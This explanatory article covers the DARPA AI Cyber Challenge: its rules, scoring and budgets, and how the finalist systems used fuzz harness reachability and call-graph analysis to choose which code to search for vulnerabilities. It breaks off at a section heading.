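# How AI Cyber Challenge systems decided which functions and files to search for vulnerabilities

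## The competition and what the systems were given

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition, held from 2023 to 2025, for programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. The programs, called cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), search a codebase for vulnerabilities, prove that they are real and write patches for them. Teams could not intervene once a round had begun. DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, but it used compiled programs that the organisers had written for the contest. AIxCC used real C and Java projects, some of them millions of lines long, and gave every team access to commercial language models.

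With projects of that size and a fixed budget, every team had to decide where to look. *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), by Theori, a security company that reached the final, puts the cost of feeding the Linux kernel once through the cheapest available model at about $130, when the model budget for the whole analysis was $100. A single pass would not have been enough anyway, because whether a shortened buffer or a missing length check is dangerous depends on code elsewhere in the program, which is missing from the input when a model is given one piece at a time.

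### What a system received and what it returned

Each challenge in the competition was one project at one version, with a deadline. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a CRS in the final received the source code, a short task description and a standard set of tools for building and running the project. The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has continuously tested open-source software since 2016. It has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). Projects in OSS-Fuzz already have build files, fuzz harnesses and sanitizer settings, so a CRS did not have to work out how to compile and run them.

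A fuzz harness is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some part of the project, such as an image decoder or an XML parser. A sanitizer is instrumentation that makes the program stop and report when it commits a certain kind of error, such as reading outside a buffer. Without one, many memory errors would go unnoticed because the program would keep running with wrong data. The C projects used AddressSanitizer and two related sanitizers. The Java projects used Jazzer, which can also detect errors such as command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a system command.

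Harnesses and sanitizers exist mainly for fuzzing, an automatic testing method. A fuzzer starts from sample inputs, called seeds, alters them at random and runs the harness on each result, often thousands of times a second. It also records coverage, meaning which code ran. When an altered input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further to get deeper into the program. When an input sets off a sanitizer, the fuzzer has found a bug. Fuzzing doesn't require understanding the code, and each attempt takes very little computing time, but it gets stuck at conditions that random changes rarely satisfy, such as a checksum or an exact keyword in a file format. All seven finalists ran fuzzers, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final that draws on the competition's database and the finalists' source code.

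A CRS's basic submission was a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which consisted of the input bytes that crash the program and the names of the harness and, where one applied, the sanitizer to use. The organisers reran the input and rejected it if the crash did not recur. A CRS could also submit a patch, which had to build, pass the project's functional tests and stop every known PoV for the vulnerability, including those found by rival teams. In some challenges the organisers sent out SARIF reports, which are static-analysis findings in a standard file format. Each report described a suspected flaw and its location, and the CRS had to judge whether it was correct. Zhang and colleagues count 13 of these reports, five of them false. The last kind of submission was a bundle, which linked two or all three of a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report for the same vulnerability.

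Challenges came in two modes. In full mode, the vulnerability could be anywhere in the project that a harness could reach. In delta mode, the CRS also received a diff, which lists the lines that a code change adds and removes, and only vulnerabilities that the change introduced or exposed counted. The crash had to occur with the change and not without it. The faulty code could be older than the change, as in DARPA's example of a diff that enables existing vulnerable code by changing a configuration setting.

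In both modes, a vulnerability counted only if an input passed through a supplied harness could crash the program, so even a serious flaw earned no points if no harness reached the code containing it. DARPA also sent out a few challenges without a harness, but these were unscored research.

### The semifinal of August 2024

DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the automation server Jenkins, the web server nginx, the database SQLite, and Apache Tika, a Java library that extracts text from documents. It announced the results at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. Seven teams advanced to the final and received $2 million each to prepare for it. Sources differ on how many competed. Trail of Bits (2024), a New York security company that was among the seven, gave the number as 39 just after the event, but a year later Trail of Bits (2025) gave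 42, as do most other accounts. Perhaps 42 teams entered and 39 delivered a system that could run, though none of these accounts explains the difference.

According to Theori, each CRS had four hours per project, three machines and $100 of model credits. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) specified machines with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory each. It also barred the systems from accessing the internet and from using any model that a team had trained or tuned itself.

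The semifinal rules gave a CRS a good deal of information about where to look. The organisers had replaced each project's real history with one very large first commit (a commit is a recorded change to the code), followed by a series of commits that they had written or adapted. Only vulnerabilities from the later commits counted. Some of those commits were harmless, and none contained more than one planted vulnerability.

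A submission had to include a PoV, the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug, and the sanitizer that the CRS expected to fire. When a fuzzer found a crash, the CRS still had to trace it to a commit, whereas a system that started from the commits already had that part of the submission.

A CRS could submit a patch only for a vulnerability that it had already proved. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a design flaw because it held back systems that were good at patching but poor at discovery. The organisers dropped the requirement for the final. According to AIxCC's results page, the entrants together found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15.

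### The final of summer 2025

The scored round of the final opened on 26 June 2025, after three unscored rehearsals, and lasted 142.7 hours. Zhang and colleagues list 48 scored challenges, 16 in full mode and 32 in delta mode, from 24 repositories. The smallest repository was libexif, a photo metadata library with 16,000 lines, and the largest was the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. Projects had between one and 55 harnesses. According to Kim and colleagues, a CRS had six hours for a delta challenge and twelve for a full one, with up to eight challenges open at once. Each team could spend $50,000 on models and $85,000 on cloud machines over the whole round.

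The challenges contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, 33 in full mode and 30 in delta mode. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past bugs, so that a language model could not recall them from its training data. Wireshark had twelve, and seven of the 24 repositories had none. A CRS had no information about how many to expect, so if it found none, the search might have been poor or the challenge might have been empty. Teams also earned points for vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, if a harness could reach them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 18 of these.

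A CRS no longer had to identify the commit that introduced a vulnerability. Delta mode still limited the search to recent changes, but the organisers now specified the change. Because the projects were public, a system could in principle have found the planted code by comparing the challenge with its own copy of the original. DARPA made this comparison grounds for disqualification, along with any attempt to recognise the organisers' programming style.

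### Scoring

A PoV was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a correct verdict on a SARIF report up to 1. Each value shrank as the deadline approached, through a time multiplier:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

An immediate submission received its full value, and a last-minute one received half. For a SARIF verdict, time was counted from when the organisers sent the report. A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch added half the sum of their values, plus up to 3 further points if it also included the right SARIF report. Teams lost points for an incorrect bundle.

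DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the CRS's submissions in that challenge that were accurate. The loss is only 0.01% at 90% accuracy, but rises to about 6% at 50% and about 13% at 40%. PoVs that did not reproduce, patches that failed to build or fixed nothing, and wrong SARIF verdicts all counted as inaccurate. A second PoV for the same vulnerability counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate, whereas in the semifinal a duplicate had lowered the score.

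In a hypothetical delta challenge with a six-hour window, a CRS submits a PoV after an hour and a half. Three quarters of the time remains, so τ is 0.875 and the PoV earns 1.75 points. The CRS submits a patch at three hours, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Bundling the two adds half their sum, 3.125, for a total of 9.375. The CRS also submits two PoVs that do not reproduce and a patch that does not build. With three accurate submissions (the PoV, the good patch and the bundle) and three inaccurate ones, r is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.9375. This lowers the challenge score by 0.59 points, to 8.79. If the CRS had made no inaccurate submissions but had sent both the PoV and the good patch an hour and a half later, it would have scored 7.875, which is 1.5 points below 9.375.

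So delay usually lost a team more points than error did. Errors could still add up, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that accuracy penalties took 16.3 points from Theori, which would otherwise have finished second instead of third. For the search, it mattered more that the multiplier applied only to what a CRS submitted. A bug candidate is a suspected vulnerability at a named place in the code that no PoV has yet confirmed. Wrong candidates lost no points if the CRS didn't submit them, so it could investigate hundreds of them and lose only time and money.

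The scoring formula did not include spending either, so two systems with the same findings at the same times scored the same. However, once a CRS exceeded its cloud or model budget, its later submissions did not count.

### The finalists

Zhang and colleagues give these results. The last column shows how much of each score came from PoVs, after the accuracy multiplier.

| Team | System | Final score | From PoVs |
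|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 | 79.6 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 | 52.4 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 | 54.3 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 52.3 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 | 47.8 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 | 70.1 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 |

The final ranking is a poor measure of which system searched best. BugBuster came sixth overall despite coming second on PoVs, because a fault in its submission code lost it most of its patch points. Patches and bundles made up more than three quarters of the winning score. Some systems broke down partway through the round, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to the released source code of all seven systems, where readers can check how each one chose its targets.

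### Why the published counts differ

DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected the number to 63. The systems found 54, which is 77% of 70 but 86% of 63. The slides AIxCC showed on stage use the older total, and Kim and colleagues also count each team's finds out of 70. In one place in the corrected announcement, DARPA wrote "63 challenges" to mean 63 vulnerabilities.

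Zhang and colleagues list 48 scored challenges from 24 repositories, with 63 challenge vulnerabilities. Their figures are safer than those in the other accounts because they worked from the competition's own records and name every project. Trail of Bits also counts 48 challenges, but from 23 repositories. Including the five challenges without harnesses, which were not scored, brings the total to 53. Kim and colleagues give 55 challenges from 30 repositories, with one more full challenge and one more delta challenge than the other accounts. They may have copied the plan that the organisers circulated before the round.

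## Dividing money, machines and time between challenges and harnesses

A CRS in the final had to decide at several levels where to look. It divided its money and machines among the open challenges. Within each challenge, it chose which harnesses to work on and which sanitizers to compile them with, then which files or functions to examine and which bug candidates to pursue. It also chose a model and a limit on attempts for each candidate.

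These numbers multiply, so ten candidates on each of 20 harnesses, with three sanitizers and five attempts per combination, come to 3,000 attempts on one challenge. Halving the number of harnesses saves as much as halving the attempts on every candidate. But a CRS chooses its harnesses early, when it has the least information about the code, and a mistake is hard to correct because no model can produce a PoV through a harness that does not reach the bug.

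In the semifinal, the organisers gave every project the same allowance. In the final, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), each team had one pool of money for a whole round of challenges. A CRS could spend $50 on one challenge and $5,000 on the next.

### How far the budget went

The scored round had 53 challenges, including five without harnesses. Split evenly among them, the $50,000 for models comes to about $940 per challenge and the $85,000 for cloud machines to about $1,600. The second rehearsal allowed less for models, with $10,000 in credits for 15 challenges, or about $670 each. Because the challenges came in batches, a CRS had to commit money to some before the others arrived.

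An even split gave each challenge the same share, however many harnesses it had. Eleven of the 48 scored challenges had a single harness, while each of the seven Wireshark challenges had about 47. Based on the harness counts that Zhang and colleagues list for each project, there were roughly 780 pairs of challenge and harness, or $64 of model credit per pair.

A CRS that gave every challenge the same amount would have had about $940 for the one harness in dav1d, a video decoder, and $20 for each harness in a Wireshark challenge. If it had given every harness the same amount, 42% of the budget would have gone to Wireshark, which contained 19% of the planted vulnerabilities. Another 7% would have gone to the network library nDPI, which had 55 harnesses and no planted vulnerabilities. Equal shares per challenge would have given Wireshark 15%, which is closer to its share of the vulnerabilities,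 but no CRS could have known that in advance.

### Team Atlanta's scheme

Team Atlanta required its system, Atlantis, to use both budgets fully. Three modules searched for bugs. Atlantis-Multilang worked on both C and Java projects, while Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java each handled one language. A fourth module wrote patches, and a fifth assessed SARIF reports.

According to Kim and colleagues, Atlantis planned to give 37.1% of its $50,000 model budget to Atlantis-Multilang, 18.6% to each of the two single-language modules, 24.8% to patching and 1% to SARIF reports. The SARIF share was a flat $500 because the organisers had fixed the number of reports in advance. The other shares follow from a rule that Atlantis applied to every challenge, which gave a quarter of the money to patching and three eighths each to two bug finders, Atlantis-Multilang and the module for the project's language.

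Atlantis set the amount for each challenge from the money left and the number of challenges still to come. Suppose the shares are equal and the system plans for 55 challenges, the number in Kim and colleagues' account. Setting aside $500 for SARIF reports leaves $49,500, so the first challenge gets $900, with $225 for patching and $337.50 for each bug finder. If it uses only $300, the other $600 returns to the pool and the next challenge gets $49,200 / 54, or about $911. An early challenge could not use money reserved for later ones, and whatever the last challenges left over went unused.

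Atlantis held its modules to these amounts by sending model requests through LiteLLM, an open-source program that forwards requests to the model providers and tracks the cost. Each module had its own access key with a spending limit.

The team held back 20% of the cloud budget for running costs such as storage and monitoring. The other $68,000 paid for about 1,500 processor cores in a full challenge, which involved searching an entire codebase, and 3,000 in a delta challenge, which involved searching around a single change. Full challenges lasted twelve hours and delta challenges six, so each type had about 18,000 core-hours.

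For each challenge, Atlantis gave eight machines fixed jobs, and five of those ran one patching agent each. It divided the remaining cores equally between Atlantis-Multilang and the single-language module. Atlantis-Multilang and Atlantis-Java then calculated their budget per harness and rented machines of a matching size, so a project with many harnesses ran each one on a smaller machine.

Atlantis-C used up to 15 machines regardless of the number of harnesses. During the challenge, its scheduler moved fuzzing jobs among them based on crashes, SARIF reports, records of past vulnerabilities, reachability and whether each fuzzer was running properly. Evidence about likely bugs first affected the division at this stage. The larger shares depended only on counts and deadlines, which is a sensible default when a system cannot distinguish a challenge with five vulnerabilities from one with none.

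Model providers also limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a customer can use per minute. With eight challenges open, one busy module could have held up the others. Anthropic's standard limits were too low for the competition, so the organisers negotiated a more than fourfold increase.

The new cap for Claude Sonnet 4 was about 1.8 million tokens a minute. Team Atlanta let Atlantis-Multilang use up to 1.125 million, the two single-language modules 375,000 each and patching 300,000. It favoured the single-language modules for the more expensive Claude Opus 4, giving them 750,000 each and Atlantis-Multilang and patching 300,000 each. The Opus limits add up to 2.1 million, twice what Anthropic allowed. They stopped any one module from using the whole allowance but did not guarantee each module its share.

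Atlantis also rationed time, allowing 30 minutes to patch each vulnerability so that it could keep up with everything open at once. This uniform limit worked badly for the largest project, Wireshark. In one Wireshark challenge, according to Zhang and colleagues, compiling the project took up most of the half hour. Atlantis failed to fix a vulnerability that one of its own patching agents could fix under laboratory conditions.

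### FuzzingBrain's wasted credits

FuzzingBrain's team learned in the rehearsals how damaging a poor choice of harness could be. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that compiled every harness in a C project separately with each of three sanitizers: AddressSanitizer; MemorySanitizer, which detects the use of memory that the program never set; and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects operations that C leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow. Dropbear, an SSH server, has 17 harnesses, so it required 51 builds.

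The system sent the builds to worker programs on about 100 cloud machines. For each build, a worker ran libFuzzer, a standard fuzzer, alongside scripts that asked models to write an input that would crash the program. By default, a script tried five models in turn, with up to five attempts each. Each script could therefore make up to 1,275 attempts across Dropbear's 51 builds, and in delta mode all of them would concern the same code change.

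In one rehearsal FuzzingBrain ran out of OpenAI credits. The team found that workers whose harness could not reach the vulnerable code had used a substantial part of the money, though Sheng and colleagues do not say how much. In the rehearsals, the system found most of its PoVs within 30 minutes and most of its vulnerabilities with AddressSanitizer. Model-written inputs produced nearly all the PoVs, and libFuzzer found only one or two.

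The team set new limits for the final:

- FuzzingBrain no longer used UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer on any project, or MemorySanitizer on projects with more than ten harnesses.
- Each worker could use models for at most 60 minutes, or 45 if another build had already led to a PoV for the same target.
- libFuzzer stopped after half of the challenge's time at the latest. It could stop after a quarter if the system already had a PoV and several builds were sharing a machine.

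Under these limits Dropbear would have 17 builds instead of 51, and its workers could use models for at most 17 hours in total. This reduces the waste, but none of the limits depends on whether a harness can reach the code in question, so a worker could still spend an hour on a harness that can't. FuzzingBrain did analyze which functions each harness could reach, but it used this analysis mainly to choose functions and call paths once a worker had its harness.

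The evidence for the limits was also biased, because it came from bugs that the system had found. If some bugs needed two hours of model work, or a sanitizer that rarely produced results, there would have been little sign of them in the rehearsals. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that FuzzingBrain would miss any vulnerability that only the discarded sanitizers could detect.

The final contained at least one such vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues report that a bug planted in dav1d was a signed integer overflow, which requires UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer to detect. Since dav1d has only one harness, keeping the sanitizer would have added a single build. The team could have covered this case by applying its ten-harness threshold to both sanitizers. FuzzingBrain might still have missed the bug, since several other teams included the sanitizer and only Trail of Bits handled the vulnerability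 correctly.

### What the teams spent

Zhang and colleagues give the spending of each team in the scored round. The percentages show how much of each budget the team used.

| Team | Models | Share of $50,000 | Cloud | Share of $85,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | 59% | $73,900 | 87% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | 42% | $18,500 | 22% | $39,600 |
| Theori | $11,500 | 23% | $20,300 | 24% | $31,800 |
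| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $12,200 | 24% | $63,200 | 74% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | $2,900 | 6% | $54,900 | 65% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | 2% | $38,700 | 46% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | $600 | 1% | $7,100 | 8% | $7,800 |

No team used up its model credits or its cloud budget. Together, the seven teams spent about 23% of the credits and 46% of the cloud money. The organisers' closing slides, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give slightly higher spending totals of $82,000 for models and $359,000 overall.

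The slides also put the cost of each successful PoV, patch, SARIF verdict or bundle at about $152, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. At that price, $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' counts and accuracy rates imply only about 430 accurate submissions, at more than $800 each. Dividing the model spending alone by 430 gives about $190, so the organisers may have left out the cost of the cloud machines.

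Teams spent little partly because the rules made it safer to spend too little than too much. The systems also had to run for days without help. lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, puts the final round at up to ten days, and Team Atlanta estimated its running costs for ten days. The round lasted only about six, so a team that had budgeted for ten would have had money left over.

Some systems stopped working long before their money ran out. FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day, and its team lost the logs that might have explained why. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped gaining points partway through the round, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a Wireshark challenge caused both stalls. The challenge's 47 compiled harnesses took up about 20.9 GB each, roughly a terabyte in total, which was enough to fill the disks of a system that had not planned for it. Having many harnesses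 could therefore exhaust storage as well as model credits.

Other differences came from the systems' designs. BugBuster, 42-b3yond-6ug's system, relied on conventional fuzzing and used models only for supporting jobs in its search, such as writing seeds, so it had little use for $50,000 of credits. In the first rehearsal, Buttercup spent only about $1,000 of the $30,000 available to find and patch a vulnerability in both challenges, according to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*.

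Teams also paid different prices for their models. In the final, Buttercup sent its models 12.8 billion input tokens, about three times as many as Atlantis, but paid $8,300 less. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Buttercup's cheaper models, and add that Atlantis had its models write longer answers. Providers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads.

The total budget did not end up limiting the search for most of the finalists, but it still affected their choices, because a CRS had to ration its money before anyone could know how many vulnerabilities it would find or whether it would still be running on the last day.

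Shellphish may have spent little on models because of a configuration error. In its post-mortem, the team reported that it had set its model budget incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the post-mortem, do not give the value or say whether it was too low, but a low limit would fit the $2,900 that Shellphish spent. The team had built at least one tool that needed a good deal of model use, Grammar Guy, in which models write and refine descriptions of a program's input format. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) described Grammar Guy as taking a sizable part of the team's model budget.

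In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the released systems and found that every finalist had to write its own code to track and limit model costs. They note that a CRS without such controls can spend more than $1,000 an hour, enough to use up the $50,000 in about two days. Their own framework, which runs these systems outside the competition, lets the user set a dollar limit for each CRS and rejects any model request that would exceed it.

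## Filtering functions by what a fuzz harness can reach

A CRS had no reason to search code that no harness could reach, since bugs there earned no points. It could identify much of that code without running the program by building a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. The CRS could follow the calls from the harness to list the reachable functions, then drop the rest before sending any code to a model. Sheng and colleagues report that when FuzzingBrain ran in full mode, this step typically cut its candidates from thousands of functions to a more manageable number, but they give no counts.

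The filter depends on the accuracy of the call graph. If the graph is missing a call, the CRS can filter out the called function, along with any functions that only it calls.

### What counts as reachable

For a harness h, the set of reachable functions is

R(h) = {f : the call graph contains a chain of calls from h to f}

If a project has several harnesses, a function is worth searching if at least one of them can reach it.

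A function that is reachable in the call graph may never run. Suppose A calls B only if a file's version number is 1, and B calls C only if the same number is 2. The graph contains the chain from A to C, but no file satisfies both conditions. Coverage can miss functions that the harness can reach, because it includes only those that have run on the inputs tried so far.

A fuzzer can run faulty code without triggering the bug. For example, a copying function with a missing length check works normally until an input is too long. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens on 42 vulnerabilities from their own Java benchmark, all of which had known triggering inputs. They ran fuzzers for eight hours with more than 100 processor cores per harness. The fuzzers never reached the dangerous code in 11 cases, reached it without triggering the bug in 16, and triggered it in 15.

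Atlantis-Java recorded these properties separately for each sink, a function or operation that is dangerous when an attacker controls its arguments. One record covers a regular expression in the text-extraction library Tika, in code that Java runs when it loads a class. The record marks the sink as reachable from every harness listed, not yet reached by any input, and not exploitable from any harness. Atlantis classified a sink as unexploitable when, for example, its argument was hard-coded or the attacker's input could not influence that argument.

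A harness and a real attacker may reach different code. A harness may pass arbitrary bytes straight to an internal function, even though the finished application always checks the data first. An application may also accept data through a network port that no harness covers. AIxCC's rules settled both cases by treating the code a harness could reach as the code an attacker could reach.

### How FuzzingBrain built its lists

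FuzzingBrain computed reachability for C projects in five steps:

1. It built the project in the standard OSS-Fuzz environment while Bear, a tool that records compiler commands, noted how the build compiled each source file.
2. It used those commands to produce LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form between source code and machine code that analysis tools can read.
3. For each harness, it linked the bitcode of the harness and the project into one module.
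4. It ran SVF, an open-source tool for analysing bitcode, to construct a call graph from the module.
5. It listed every function reachable from the harness's entry point and then searched breadth-first for call paths to each one. A breadth-first search starts with the functions that the harness calls directly, moves on to the functions that those call, and so on, which means that it finds short paths before long ones.

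The second step took a good deal of work because simply asking the compiler for bitcode often failed when header files were missing, and some files still failed when the team used the recorded commands. After the team added common header locations and compiler settings by hand, FuzzingBrain could produce bitcode for over 95% of the source files in the projects it tested. The remaining files could still matter. Losing a file at the edge of a program removes only a few functions from the analysis, but losing the one that contains the main parsing routine can make nearly every function appear unreachable from the harness.

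For Java, the team used CodeQL, which turns source code into a database that users can query. The team wrote one query to find reachable functions and another to find call paths. There could be as many as 100,000 pairs of harness and function, so the system sent the path queries in batches of 1,000. The analysis took under five minutes for typical projects such as Tika and the compression library Commons Compress.

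FuzzingBrain's workers could request a function's source and location, all functions reachable from a harness, or the call paths between a harness and a function. In full mode, models chose suspect functions from the reachable ones. Some strategies also used the call paths to guide a model towards a suspect function. They prompted the model separately for each path, requesting an input that would follow it, and if every attempt failed, they tried once more with all the paths together.

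### An example with a function pointer

A C program can store a function's address in a variable, called a function pointer, and later call the function through that variable. Such a call is indirect because the line of code that makes it does not name the function being called. Programs often choose file decoders and protocol handlers this way, so indirect calls are common in code that handles untrusted input.

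Consider an invented image library with ten functions and one harness:

```
harness
 └─ load_image
     ├─ read_header
     └─ [function pointer]
         ├─ decode_png ── inflate_rows
         └─ decode_gif ── expand_lzw

save_image ── write_rows
hash_buffer
print_usage
```

`load_image` reads the header, looks up the format in a table of decoders and calls the matching one. The bug is in `expand_lzw`, which unpacks GIF data. `hash_buffer` takes the same argument types as the decoders, and another part of the program stores its address for a different purpose, but it is never in the decoder table.

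A strict call graph contains only calls that name their target, so it stops at the function pointer and keeps two of the ten functions. A type-based graph connects the indirect call to every function whose address the program stores and whose argument and return types match the call. It keeps both decoders and the functions they call, but it also wrongly keeps `hash_buffer`.

Points-to analysis is more precise because it traces which addresses the program could have placed in the pointer. In this case it finds only the two decoders. A CRS can also run the program on sample files and record the calls that occur, but if all the samples are PNG files, it will not record the call to the GIF decoder.

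| Method | Functions sent to the model | Is `expand_lzw` among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict call graph | 2 | No |
| Strict graph plus calls seen on PNG samples | 4 | No |
| Points-to analysis | 6 | Yes |
| Type-based call graph | 7 | Yes |
| No filter | 10 | Yes |

If every function costs the same to read, using the strict graph saves 80% of the cost but misses the bug. Using the type-based graph saves 30% and keeps the bug in the search, along with one irrelevant function. The strict graph under-approximates the program's behaviour by leaving out calls that can happen, while the type-based graph over-approximates it by including calls that cannot.

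Over-approximation adds few functions in this example because only three have the right type. In a large C project, hundreds of functions may take a single untyped pointer as their argument. A type-based graph connects each indirect call of that type to all of them, and through them to everything they call. The list of reachable functions can then cover most of the program, so the filter removes very little.

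### What FuzzingBrain's limits could lose

FuzzingBrain returned at most 20 call paths between a harness and a function. Programs can easily exceed that cap, because five successive points with two alternatives each give 32 paths. The function stays on the reachable list, but the paths given to the model may omit the one on which the program skips a check. Since a breadth-first search finds short paths first, the cap probably removed mostly long paths.

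The system also limited paths to 50 calls in C and 10 in Java. In the rehearsals, the team had found C vulnerabilities deep inside long chains of calls, while exploitable Java code tended to be closer to the entry point. A Java function eleven calls from the harness would have had no path to guide a model, even if it was on the reachable list. The team allowed most loops in the graph because functions in real programs often call themselves indirectly, so the limit also kept the Java search from running forever on recursive code.

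Large C projects caused more serious problems because their linked modules could exceed 50 MB, and SVF often ran for more than an hour on them or ran out of memory. FuzzingBrain therefore trimmed large modules to about 25 MB and used a lightweight type-based analysis. Trimming removes some functions and makes others appear unreachable because their only callers were removed. Type-based matching adds false calls among the functions that remain. The resulting list can therefore be too long and still lack the vulnerable function. Sheng and colleagues do not explain how the system chose what to trim.

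If SVF had not finished after ten minutes, FuzzingBrain returned an empty list. This was the most damaging of the limits, because a worker received the same empty list whether the analysis had failed or the harness reached nothing. The largest projects were the most likely to time out, and they were also where a filter would have saved the most money. For Java, the team had written a fallback that matched calls to methods by class and name when CodeQL failed or took too long, but the paper describes no equivalent for C. Even a strict graph, or a list of all the functions in the files nearest to the harness, would have been better than an empty list.

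### How Team Atlanta merged several call graphs

Team Atlanta built its most thorough reachability analysis for SARIF reports because static-analysis tools often report flaws in code that no harness can reach. The rest of Atlantis could access the results through a library. CodeQL supplied the main graph. SVF added points-to analysis for C, and SootUp, a Java analysis framework, added calls whose target depends on an object's type.

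Java programs make such calls all the time. If a method receives a `Parser` object and calls `parse`, the code that runs depends on the object's class. SootUp can connect the call to the matching method in every subclass, or only in subclasses that the program instantiates somewhere. Both approaches resemble the type-based graph in the example above, but the second leaves out more false targets.

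Atlantis also added calls that it had observed at run time. For C, it used DynamoRIO, which instruments a compiled program while it runs, so it didn't need an extra build that could fail. For Java, the team modified Jazzer to record function calls instead of coverage. Recording one indirect call can make many more functions reachable in the graph. In the example, a single GIF file that reaches `decode_gif` is enough to add the missing call, even if the decoder then rejects the file. The graph already contained the direct call from `decode_gif` to `expand_lzw`, so `expand_lzw` becomes reachable too.

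The merged graph distinguished between strong and weak connections. Direct calls and calls observed at run time were strong, while those inferred by pointer analysis were weak. Atlantis then gave each location one of three labels:

- *Certain* meant that at least one path consisted entirely of strong connections.
- *Possible* meant that every path included a weak one.
- *Unlikely* meant that the graph contained no path.

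In the image library, with the points-to graph, `read_header` would be labelled Certain, `expand_lzw` Possible and `save_image` Unlikely. After the GIF trace, `expand_lzw` would become Certain. "Certain" is too strong a word, since direct calls can still depend on conditions that no single input can satisfy all at once. But the labels allow a different cut-off for each part of Atlantis, depending on how much risk is acceptable there, whereas a simple list would have forced the same cut-off on all of them.

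When an analysis was likely to exceed its memory or time limit, Atlantis switched to one that needed less. It started with points-to analysis of the whole program, then tried extracting only the part that a harness could reach, and finally used direct calls alone. The graph of direct calls misses the same calls as the strict graph in the example, but it would still keep two functions, while an analysis that returned nothing would keep none.

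Kim and colleagues tested the static graphs on vulnerabilities from their benchmarks. They converted inputs known to trigger these vulnerabilities into SARIF reports and checked whether each graph showed the reported location as reachable.

| Language | Call graph | Known-reachable bugs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| C | CodeQL | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| C | SVF | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| C | CodeQL and SVF | 28 of 31 (90%) |
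| Java | CodeQL | 20 of 57 (35%) |
| Java | SootUp | 44 of 57 (77%) |
| Java | CodeQL and SootUp | 45 of 57 (79%) |

If Atlantis had used the best of these Java graphs as a strict filter, it would have discarded about a fifth of the bugs before any model analyzed them. The test did not include calls observed at run time, so the full system may have done better. But every location in the test was reachable, so a graph that connected every function to every other would have scored 100% without filtering out anything. The test measured how many bugs each graph would lose, but not how many functions it would remove.

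FuzzingBrain used SVF for C and CodeQL for Java, the weaker single tool for each language in this test. The comparison is only suggestive, because the test used a basic CodeQL analysis, while FuzzingBrain's team wrote its own queries to handle difficulties such as dynamic loading. The basic analysis had a 35% success rate, which suggests those queries had a lot to make up for.

### Call graphs built by models

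Java calls made through reflection are hard for any static tool to trace, because the program looks up the method by name while it is running, and the name may come from the input. In an example Kim and colleagues take from Jenkins code, the program reads a method name from a list of strings, finds a method of that name in the class `UserRemoteConfig` that accepts one string, and calls it.

Atlantis-Java asked a model which methods such a call was likely to reach. It used the answer to write a query for Joern, another code-analysis tool, and connected the call to every method that matched, which in this case meant every method of the class that takes a single string. Some of the connections might be false, but the model had narrowed an unlimited choice to a short list, and the query ensured that every method on the list existed.

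Atlantis-Multilang had models build their own call graph. One agent (a model that works in a loop with tools such as code search) read the harness and picked out functions that received the fuzzer's bytes or passed them on. A second agent searched each of these functions for dangerous operations, listed the functions that each one called, and repeated the process on those. Code-search tools located the definition of each function, which reduced the risk that the model would invent one. The agent could also consult the calls recorded at run time. It sent each suspicious function for closer checking immediately, without waiting for the rest of the graph.

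This method can handle an indirect call when the surrounding code makes the intended target clear to a reader, and it works the same way in C and Java. However, building the graph requires model calls, and the graph was meant to reduce how much code is sent to models. The method still reduces that amount by starting at the harness and following the input, so the agents never read distant parts of the project.

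It also depends on a harness that calls the code under test. Kim and colleagues give the web server nginx as a case where this fails. Its harness communicates with the server through a network socket, so it may never call the server's internal functions. The agent that reads the harness then has little to start from. A conventional call graph has the same problem, because sending bytes to a socket is not a function call to the code that receives them.

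### What Atlantis did with the paths

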